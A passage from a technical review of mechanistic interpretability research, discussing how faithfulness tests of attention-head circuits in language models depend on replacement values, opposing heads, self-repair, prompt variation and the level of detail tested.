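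In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* still used the distance score to compare methods on Llama 3.1. Shared scores make such comparisons possible, but $f$ depends on what replaces the rest of the model. A method can therefore rank first even if its circuits rely on constant outputs from parts of the model they don't include.

### Keeping only the named heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested a larger circuit. Each line of their prompts contains a sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label, and the model has to label the last sentence in the same way. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers of 32 heads.

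In Gao and Gao's account, heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the vector at its label. At the final arrow, "reader" heads attend to the labels that followed sentences of the same class as the last sentence, and copy them. They score the model by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 1 means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

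The faithfulness test kept 67 named heads and the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. Everything before that arrow ran as usual. The test therefore shows how well the named heads read the labels, but not whether they can write the information stored there.

The circuit failed at first, when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text. On prompts with the rare labels "zorp" and "quil", the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, about the same as when keeping a random set of heads of the same size (−0.83) or no heads at all (−0.82).

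Gao and Gao attribute this to the replacement values, which were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages over similar prompts would have been. Replacing about a thousand heads this way pushes the vector at the arrow outside the range that the late layers normally receive, so the test doesn't distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones. The named heads did no better than no heads at all, which supports this explanation because single interventions had already shown that some of them matter.

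In the later test, the replacement values came from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. Gao and Gao had also added 12 heads they found by ablating heads one at a time, bringing the total to 79. The next table gives the results, with margins calculated from the differences they report. "Symbol labels" are "foo" and "bar".

| | Rare labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.14 | 0.55 |
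| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 79 heads, plain ratio | 59% | 49% |
| 79 heads, usual score | 51% | 59% |

Gao and Gao summarise this as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. When the replacement values are averages over matching prompts instead of values from single prompts, the plain ratios are 77% and 60%. The random set restores almost nothing, so the named heads clearly do something specific. But the replacement values and the set of heads both changed between the two tests, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the 12 added heads.

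A small error in choosing the prompts that supplied replacement values changed the results substantially. In an earlier version of the test, each prompt's replacement values came from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with the other pair of labels. On symbol labels, this made the 79 heads appear to beat the intact model by 0.49, but they fell short of it by 0.28 when the replacement values came from prompts with matching labels.

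### Where the rest of the margin comes from

To locate the missing part, Gao and Gao ablated the unnamed heads in one range of layers at a time.

| Layers | Change in margin, rare labels | Change in margin, symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| 20–27 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| 28–35 | +0.17 | +0.09 |

Most of the loss comes from the first 20 layers, but no small group of heads there is responsible. When Gao and Gao ablated each of the 640 heads separately, only one ablation lowered the margin by more than 0.03, and 636 changed it by less than 0.02. Adding the four heads with the largest effects to the circuit left the gap about as large.

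They conclude that the early layers contribute through hundreds of tiny effects. A loss of 0.29 spread evenly over about 600 heads is roughly 0.0005 per head, far too small to detect by ablating heads one at a time on 144 prompts. Interactions between heads could also account for some of the loss. In layers 22 and 23, ablating the unnamed heads together had lowered the margin by 0.36 on rare labels, although the effects of ablating them separately added up to only 0.01. Removing some of those heads alone improved the margin, but removing them once the others were gone did not.

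A list of important heads can leave out a substantial part of the computation even when no single omission is a mistake. Gao and Gao treat the early layers as the circuit's input because those layers compute the class of the last sentence. This boundary is reasonable for explaining how the model reads its labels, but the resulting explanation doesn't cover the whole task.

Gao and Gao later added 110 heads found using ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. With these 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, the margin was higher than the intact model's by 1.26 on rare labels and 0.89 on symbol labels. They therefore call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. A random set of the same size lost 0.98 and 0.64, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But if faithfulness means a small gap between the circuit and the model, the 189 heads are less faithful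 than the original 79, whose gaps were 0.47 and 0.28.

### Why a circuit can score above 100%

One of Andersen and colleagues' pruned circuits also outperformed the full model. On the later-year task in GPT-2 large, ordinary pruning kept 186 of the 720 heads, which restored 106.90% of the logit difference. Most likely, the circuit includes too few of the heads that oppose the right answer, which is also how Hsu and colleagues explain such scores.

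Gao and Gao measured the effect directly. They identified 24 "brake" heads, which lower the score of the label the model saw most recently. Removing these heads together raised the margin on new prompts by 1.39, from about 0.68, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. The brakes offset the readers' tendency to attend more to recent labels, and without them the model prefers whichever label came last. A circuit without the brakes would score about 300% on faithfulness but leave out how the model corrects for the order of the examples.

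Opposing heads can also reduce accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth. The labels followed a hidden rule, such as whether the sum is greater than 7, drawn from one of two families of rules. Wang tested one set of heads on separate prompts to find "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which oppose it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%.

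The size of this benefit depends on the replacement value. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. The cancellers' role also depends on the task. One group that opposed the right label on a number task supported the right answer on an antonym task. A head may therefore oppose the answer on the task under study because it is useful on other tasks.

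A score of exactly 100% can also hide heads whose effects cancel out. In the smallest of the three models, on one family of rules, zeroing the eight writers lowered the difference in log-probability between the two labels by 0.25, and zeroing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all 14 left it almost unchanged. A circuit with every head except these 14 would therefore look almost perfectly faithful by this measure, despite lacking two groups with clear effects.

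A circuit that omits opposing heads can still explain how a model is able to reach the right answer. The distance score in *MIB* detects overshooting, but not omissions that cancel out. To detect those, researchers need to remove each group separately, as Wang did, or use the completeness test, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a head that researchers have removed, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the name movers reduced performance by only 5% because backup name movers compensated. That figure greatly understates what the name movers do in the intact model.

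Compensation can also be partial. In Gao and Gao's circuit, two heads in layers 22 and 23 pass the class of the last sentence to the readers. Gao and Gao replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose last sentence had the other class, and the margin fell by 0.53. When they also held the feed-forward blocks in the last six layers at their original outputs, it fell by 0.66. Those blocks had made up for 0.13, or about a fifth of the larger drop. This figure is approximate because the confidence intervals of the two effects overlap. It also measures compensation for a misleading signal, which may differ from compensation for a missing one.

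Self-repair varies in strength. In Wang's experiments, zeroing writers and cancellers together had an effect within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects. If either group had strongly compensated for the loss of the other, the difference would probably have been larger.

Faithfulness scores depend on whether the backup head is inside or outside the circuit. Suppose the main head contributes 1.0 to the answer, and the backup contributes 0.1 when the main head is intact and 0.95 when it is ablated. The full model scores 1.1. A circuit with only the main head scores 1.0, or 91% of the full model's score, if the ablated backup contributes nothing. A circuit with only the backup scores 0.95, or 86%. The two scores are similar, even though the backup contributes less than a tenth of the intact model's score.

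Ablating everything outside a circuit, unlike removing single heads, prevents backups outside the circuit from compensating. A high score is therefore good evidence that the circuit can do the task by itself, but it doesn't show that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task when the rest of the model is running. In this example, measuring the heads' contributions in the intact model would show whether it does.

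### What a pruned model shows about the original

If a pruned model still does a task, the remaining heads are sufficient for it, given the values that replace the others. The original model may still do the task differently, because many different sets of heads may be sufficient. When Andersen and colleagues pruned GPT-2 large for the task of completing a repeated name, one set of 121 heads restored 96.77% of the logit difference, compared with 90.90% for the reference circuit, although it lacked 24 of that circuit's 67 heads. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a similar result, that a circuit found by path patching may not be the only one or the smallest.

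Comparing a circuit with random ones helps to rule out the possibility that almost any set of heads would work as well. Hsu and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones of increasing size, drawing ten at each size. Their circuits for the indirect-object and later-year tasks contained only 0.4% and 5.5% of the model's parts, respectively, but were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the parts. This is strong evidence that the selected heads are special, but another set could work equally well.

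A direct test would explain the pruned model first and then check the explanation in the original. Andersen and colleagues' comparison of circuits found with and without pruning comes close. Averaged over their five tasks and four models, 64% of the heads found without pruning were also found with it, and 72% of the heads found with pruning were also found without it. The two procedures therefore give overlapping but clearly different lists of heads. Even a perfect match would not show that the heads play the same roles. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the discarded heads were switched off during path patching or only excluded from the search. If they were only excluded, the comparison doesn't involve explaining a pruned model.

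For one prompt, Gao and Gao mean-ablated every unnamed head at the final arrow and compared the vector there with the intact model's at each layer. After the first layer the two hardly differed, but near the end the difference was 17% of the vector's length. That is a moderate change for an intervention on most of the model's heads, but we can't tell from a single prompt how typical it is. The length of the difference also doesn't show whether it affects the directions that later layers use.

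Attention patterns found in a pruned model also need to be checked in the full model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) examines the heads that survive pruning on the indirect-object task. At the last token, most of the surviving heads in two late layers attend to the indirect object, and others attend to the repeated name. The paper labels heads that attend to the repeated name "S-inhibitors" if their output directly lowers that name's score. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads instead change where the name movers attend. The similar names could suggest that both models use the same mechanism. To apply the explanation to the unpruned model, researchers would have to check that the heads attend to the same words there, and that ablating them has the predicted effect while all the other heads are running.

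Gao and Gao's work is less open to this objection, because they inferred the roles of their heads mainly from interventions in the intact model and used the keep-only test as a check. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the 189 heads and keeping the rest, on a version of the model trained to follow instructions. This lowered the margin by 1.00 on rare labels and 0.61 on symbol labels, about the same as ablating every head (1.00 and 0.60). At the final arrow, the remaining heads therefore can't do the task without the circuit, which the keep-only test alone could not have shown.

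## How head importance and circuits change from prompt to prompt

A head can have the same attention pattern on every prompt and still matter on only some of them. Researchers usually report a head's importance as its average effect over many prompts, which hides this variation. Suppose ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the others, while ablating head B lowers it by 0.1 on every prompt. Both heads have a mean effect of 0.1. Ablating a third head, C, lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.5 on the other half, so its mean effect is zero.

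Researchers can instead find the important heads for each prompt separately and combine the lists. The union keeps every head that matters on at least one prompt, and the intersection keeps only those that matter on all of them. The table shows which of the three heads each rule keeps. For rules that use single-prompt results, an effect in either direction counts.

| Rule | Head A | Head B | Head C |
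|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect of at least 0.05 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Mean effect of at least 0.2 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Effect of at least 0.05 on some prompt (union) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Effect of at least 0.05 on every prompt (intersection) | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Effect of at least 0.5 on some prompt (union) | Kept | Dropped | Kept |

No threshold on the mean can separate A from B. The union and the intersection can, but they become unreliable as the number of prompts grows. Suppose errors are independent across prompts. If noise makes each irrelevant head look important on 1% of prompts, the union over 100 prompts includes about 63% of the irrelevant heads. If the test misses each important head on 5% of prompts, the intersection over 100 prompts keeps fewer than 1% of the heads that matter on all of them. Reporting the share of prompts on which each head matters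 is more informative.

### Retrieval heads

Some heads copy information from a long text into the model's answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them retrieval heads. They inserted a short sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the needle answers. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its largest attention weight to that token in the needle and the model then output it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. Heads that scored above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads, and they made up about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model.

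This score has the same problem as the mean effect. A head that copies the whole needle in one test out of ten scores 0.1, and so does a head that copies a tenth of the needle in every test. Wu and colleagues also measured how often a head was active, meaning that it copied at least one token. The first head would be active in 10% of tests and the second in 100%. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 of the 1,024 heads were active in every test, as were 36 heads in a version of Yi-6B. Weaker retrieval heads were active only for certain tokens and texts. However, a head that was active in every test may have copied only one token each time.

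Retrieval heads affect the models' answers. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. When an intact model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, as dormant heads do.

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same definition to each output token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active per token, with a standard deviation of almost 8, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads with the highest average scores. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35. With a list of 100 heads, it fell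 to 0.12.

Going by Lin and colleagues' own figures, the longer list includes nearly all of the active heads, although they conclude that it misses most of them. If one set has 13 heads and the other has 100, the index can't exceed 0.13, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. An average of 0.1236 therefore means that at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads, or about 95%, were on the list of 100. By the same reasoning, at least seven of the 13 were on the list of 20. The active heads change from token to token, but nearly all of them come from the same tenth of this model's heads.

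The choice within that tenth still matters. For each token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the active heads, then switched those heads off and generated the token again. Retrieval failed almost completely. Switching off the same number of heads, on average, from the top of the fixed list did much less damage. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers picked them after seeing which heads attended to the right token. But it shows that a head's average score is a poor guide to whether the model needs it for a particular token.

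Other heads partly took over. When Lin and colleagues switched off five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads were on the list of 20. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% by the time they had switched off 20 heads.

Researchers still use fixed lists of heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines retrieval heads as those that copy more often than a set threshold. *DySCO* (2026) picks heads by how much attention they give from the question to the relevant text in examples from realistic tasks. The term "retrieval head" can therefore refer to different heads in different papers.

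### Heads that a model can skip

If the important heads vary with the input, so do the heads that a model can do without, which is called contextual sparsity. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads to switch off separately for each input, so the 12.2% they could switch off is an average across inputs. Head A in the example above is unnecessary on nine prompts out of ten, but a model without it would lose 1.0 on the tenth. A head is safe to delete only if the model can do without it on every prompt that matters to the user.

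The heads a model needs also depend on where the answer comes from. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a passage and a question about it. In one set of prompts, they replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible wrong one, such as New York for the location of the Space Needle, and studied how the models repeated it. In another, they replaced the answer with something like a punctuation mark, so the models had to answer from memory.

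They then replaced heads' outputs at the last token with values from a corrupted prompt. Replacing about ten heads was enough to push the probability of the original answer below 5% when the answer came from the passage, but a comparable effect required replacing more than 30 heads when it came from memory. Few of the most important heads were the same for both kinds of answer.

Some heads in the circuit for reading the passage attend strongly to the answer in the text. Basu and colleagues found that these heads still do so when the model answers from memory. The heads' attention pattern therefore doesn't show whether the model is using the information they take from the text.

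In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) found support for the division between reading and remembering. They estimated each head's contribution to the answer by tracing the output back through the network. They then scored each head by its average contribution on questions with a passage that contradicts the answer stored in the model's weights, minus its average on questions without a passage. They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 heads of the relevant type lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing parametric heads had little effect on answers from a passage.

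Heads that contribute about equally with and without a passage would be on neither list, however important they are for answering questions in general.

### The same head at different positions

A head's importance can also vary by position within a prompt. For example, the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit matter because of what they write at the token "and". Many automatic search methods ignore this variation and sum the score of each connection between components over all positions.

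*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors caused by summing a connection's scores across positions. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the search ranks it last. A connection can also rank below another that has smaller effects at more positions. For example, one that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two.

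To see how common these errors are, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task using two pairs of scoring rules. Only one rule in each pair allowed the error. In both comparisons, about 17% of the top 1% of connections differed between the two rankings. When they applied a single rule to different subsets of the prompts, only about 4% differed.

Their own method scores every connection at every position using the linear approximation introduced earlier. It also scores connections between positions by estimating what happens when a head receives a corrupted query at the position it writes to, or a corrupted key or value from a position it reads.

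Prompts of different lengths don't have matching positions, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans according to their role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war", and in another prompt it is "Black Plague". A language model can define and label the spans. The choice of spans affects the result. For the later-year task, small circuits were less faithful when all four digits of the first year were in one span than when the first two digits were separated from the last two.

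Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position on all three tasks tested, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Part of the reduction comes from how connections are counted. A circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position, so a connection that matters at only one of 15 positions counts 15 times. But the test of the smaller circuit is also stricter, because the researchers ablate that connection at the other 14 positions, and the circuit still works.

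The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. For example, if the spans for the indirect-object task are "indirect object" and "subject", sentences that begin "John and Mary" and "Mary and John" can't share a position-aware circuit when John is the subject of both.

### Circuits for reworded prompts

There is evidence that GPT-2 small does treat these two name orders differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why each head attends where it does:

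1. Start with the heads that directly affect the score of the answer, and take each pair of words between which such a head attends.
2. Split the vectors at these words into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution into the directions that the head's queries and keys respond to.
3. Remove the most influential pieces until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Each removed piece is a signal, and the component that wrote it joins the circuit.
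4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that have joined, working back towards the input.

The method doesn't need a corrupted prompt. It removes a contribution entirely instead of replacing it with another, so it can in principle detect contributions that are the same on every prompt.

Franco and colleagues used indirect-object prompts with both name orders and 15 different wordings, and kept those that the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many signals each pair shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording. A prompt change that has little effect on one model's circuits may therefore alter another's.

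The name mover head 9.9 is in the circuits for both name orders in GPT-2 small, but very different signals determine where it attends in each. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word, so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, this signal wouldn't identify it, and the head's attention depends on more general cues about sentence structure.

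These descriptions are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote them, and another judged whether they fitted examples of each signal better than random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed this test. The finding that head 9.9 receives different signals comes from comparing the signals directly, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

In the multilingual model mGPT, the same approach grouped circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts first by name order and then, within each order, by language.

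Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit traced on one name order works on the other, so their results don't show that the original 26-head circuit fails on reworded prompts. Other work suggests that the original circuit's performance varies. Miller and colleagues found that it scored higher when the repeated name came first. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that the circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

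### Faithfulness on which prompts?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the mix of prompts in the test set, and it may not match the circuit's performance on any one kind of prompt. Suppose a circuit restores 95% of the logit difference for one name order and 60% for the other, and the full model's average logit difference is the same for both. The circuit scores 77.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 91.5% on one with nine times as many prompts of the first kind.

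A circuit can also have a high average score while missing a head that matters on some prompts. If the full model's average logit difference is 3.5, leaving out head A from the earlier example lowers the circuit's average by 0.1, or about 3%, but lowers its logit difference by 1.0 on one prompt in ten. A random sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none of these prompts.

Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting scores separately for each type of prompt and testing circuits on wordings they didn't use in the search. If a circuit works on new wordings, the explanation applies more widely. If it fails, the model may be using a different mechanism, or the search may have left out heads that the original prompts didn't require.

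### Different circuits for one mechanism

Finding different circuits on different prompts doesn't prove that the model works differently on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in the 2026 paper *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing only how common the words were. In their task, a sequence consists of five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens and then the first five again. The model must then output the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency.

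They searched for circuits with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those whose resample ablation hardly changes the output. They ran it on three independent samples for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In every model except the smallest, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's connections from the model reduced accuracy almost to zero.

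The table shows how much the circuits had in common. Overlap is the Jaccard index of their connections, and the "core" contains the connections found in all five sets. The last column shows how much adding the connections specific to one set helped on the other sets, as a share of how much it helped on that set.

| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Circuit accuracy kept by the core | Benefit on other sets |
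|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In the largest model, two circuits of equal size would share about 54% of their connections if they came from different word sets, and about 56% if they came from the same set. The 54% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model handles common and rare words differently. Most of the difference between circuits from different sets comes from the search itself. When several connections can do the same job, small differences between samples can determine which ones ACDC keeps.

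The connections that seemed specific to one set were also useful on the others. In Pythia 1.4B, adding them to the core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own set and 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Only 1% of them appeared in all three samples. A larger core of connections found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the smaller core lacked, except in the smallest model.

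The smaller core contains the usual induction mechanism. Previous-token heads were more common there than elsewhere, and in Pythia 1.4B the core included all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern. First-token heads were rarer in the core, perhaps partly because resample ablation can't detect constant outputs.

The corrupted prompts may also make the circuits look more alike in function than they are. These prompts change only the second occurrence of the five-token prefix, so all components produce the same outputs on both prompts at the first 16 positions. The test therefore leaves everything the model computes there intact, whichever connections a circuit includes, including the step in which a previous-token head records, at the target, which token came before it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zero ablation instead, circuit accuracy in the larger models fell close to chance.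 The circuits may rely on constant outputs from components outside them, or the zeros may have disrupted the model.

### How the level of detail changes the result

Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared two ways of testing the same circuits. An edge-level test keeps only the connections the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, which is closer to keeping whole heads. In Pythia 1.4B, the core was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and about 97% accurate in the source-level test.

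They recommend edge-level tests because the looser source-level test gives a circuit credit for connections it doesn't include. That is right if the explanation is a diagram of connections. But the source-level result is also informative for someone who only wants to know which heads matter, since it suggests that largely the same components are enough for common and rare words. The circuits differ mainly in the connections between those components.

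The main evidence for a single mechanism is that the circuits work on each other's prompts. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

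This is a good check, although the two routes in these models were unusually distinct. A pretrained model might use two mechanisms that share most of their heads, which would be harder to detect. The search also made one decision about each connection for all positions, so it could have missed differences in the positions at which the model uses a connection.

In a smaller experiment, the same Pythia models chose between "is" and "are" to agree with a common or rare noun. Connections specific to one frequency band gave 94% to 99% as much benefit on the other bands. Only one of the five models did significantly better on the band used in the search, by 1.9 percentage points.

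Varying word frequency is a mild change, because the task still needs the same steps. Changing the order of the names could require different steps, and the signals reaching head 9.9 suggest that in GPT-2 small it does. The same test could help settle this, by tracing a circuit on "John and Mary" and running it on "Mary and John" with the rest of the model ablated. If the circuit works equally well, the differences in signals may not matter much. If it fails, the model probably has two ways of finding the indirect object, even though both end at the same name mover head.
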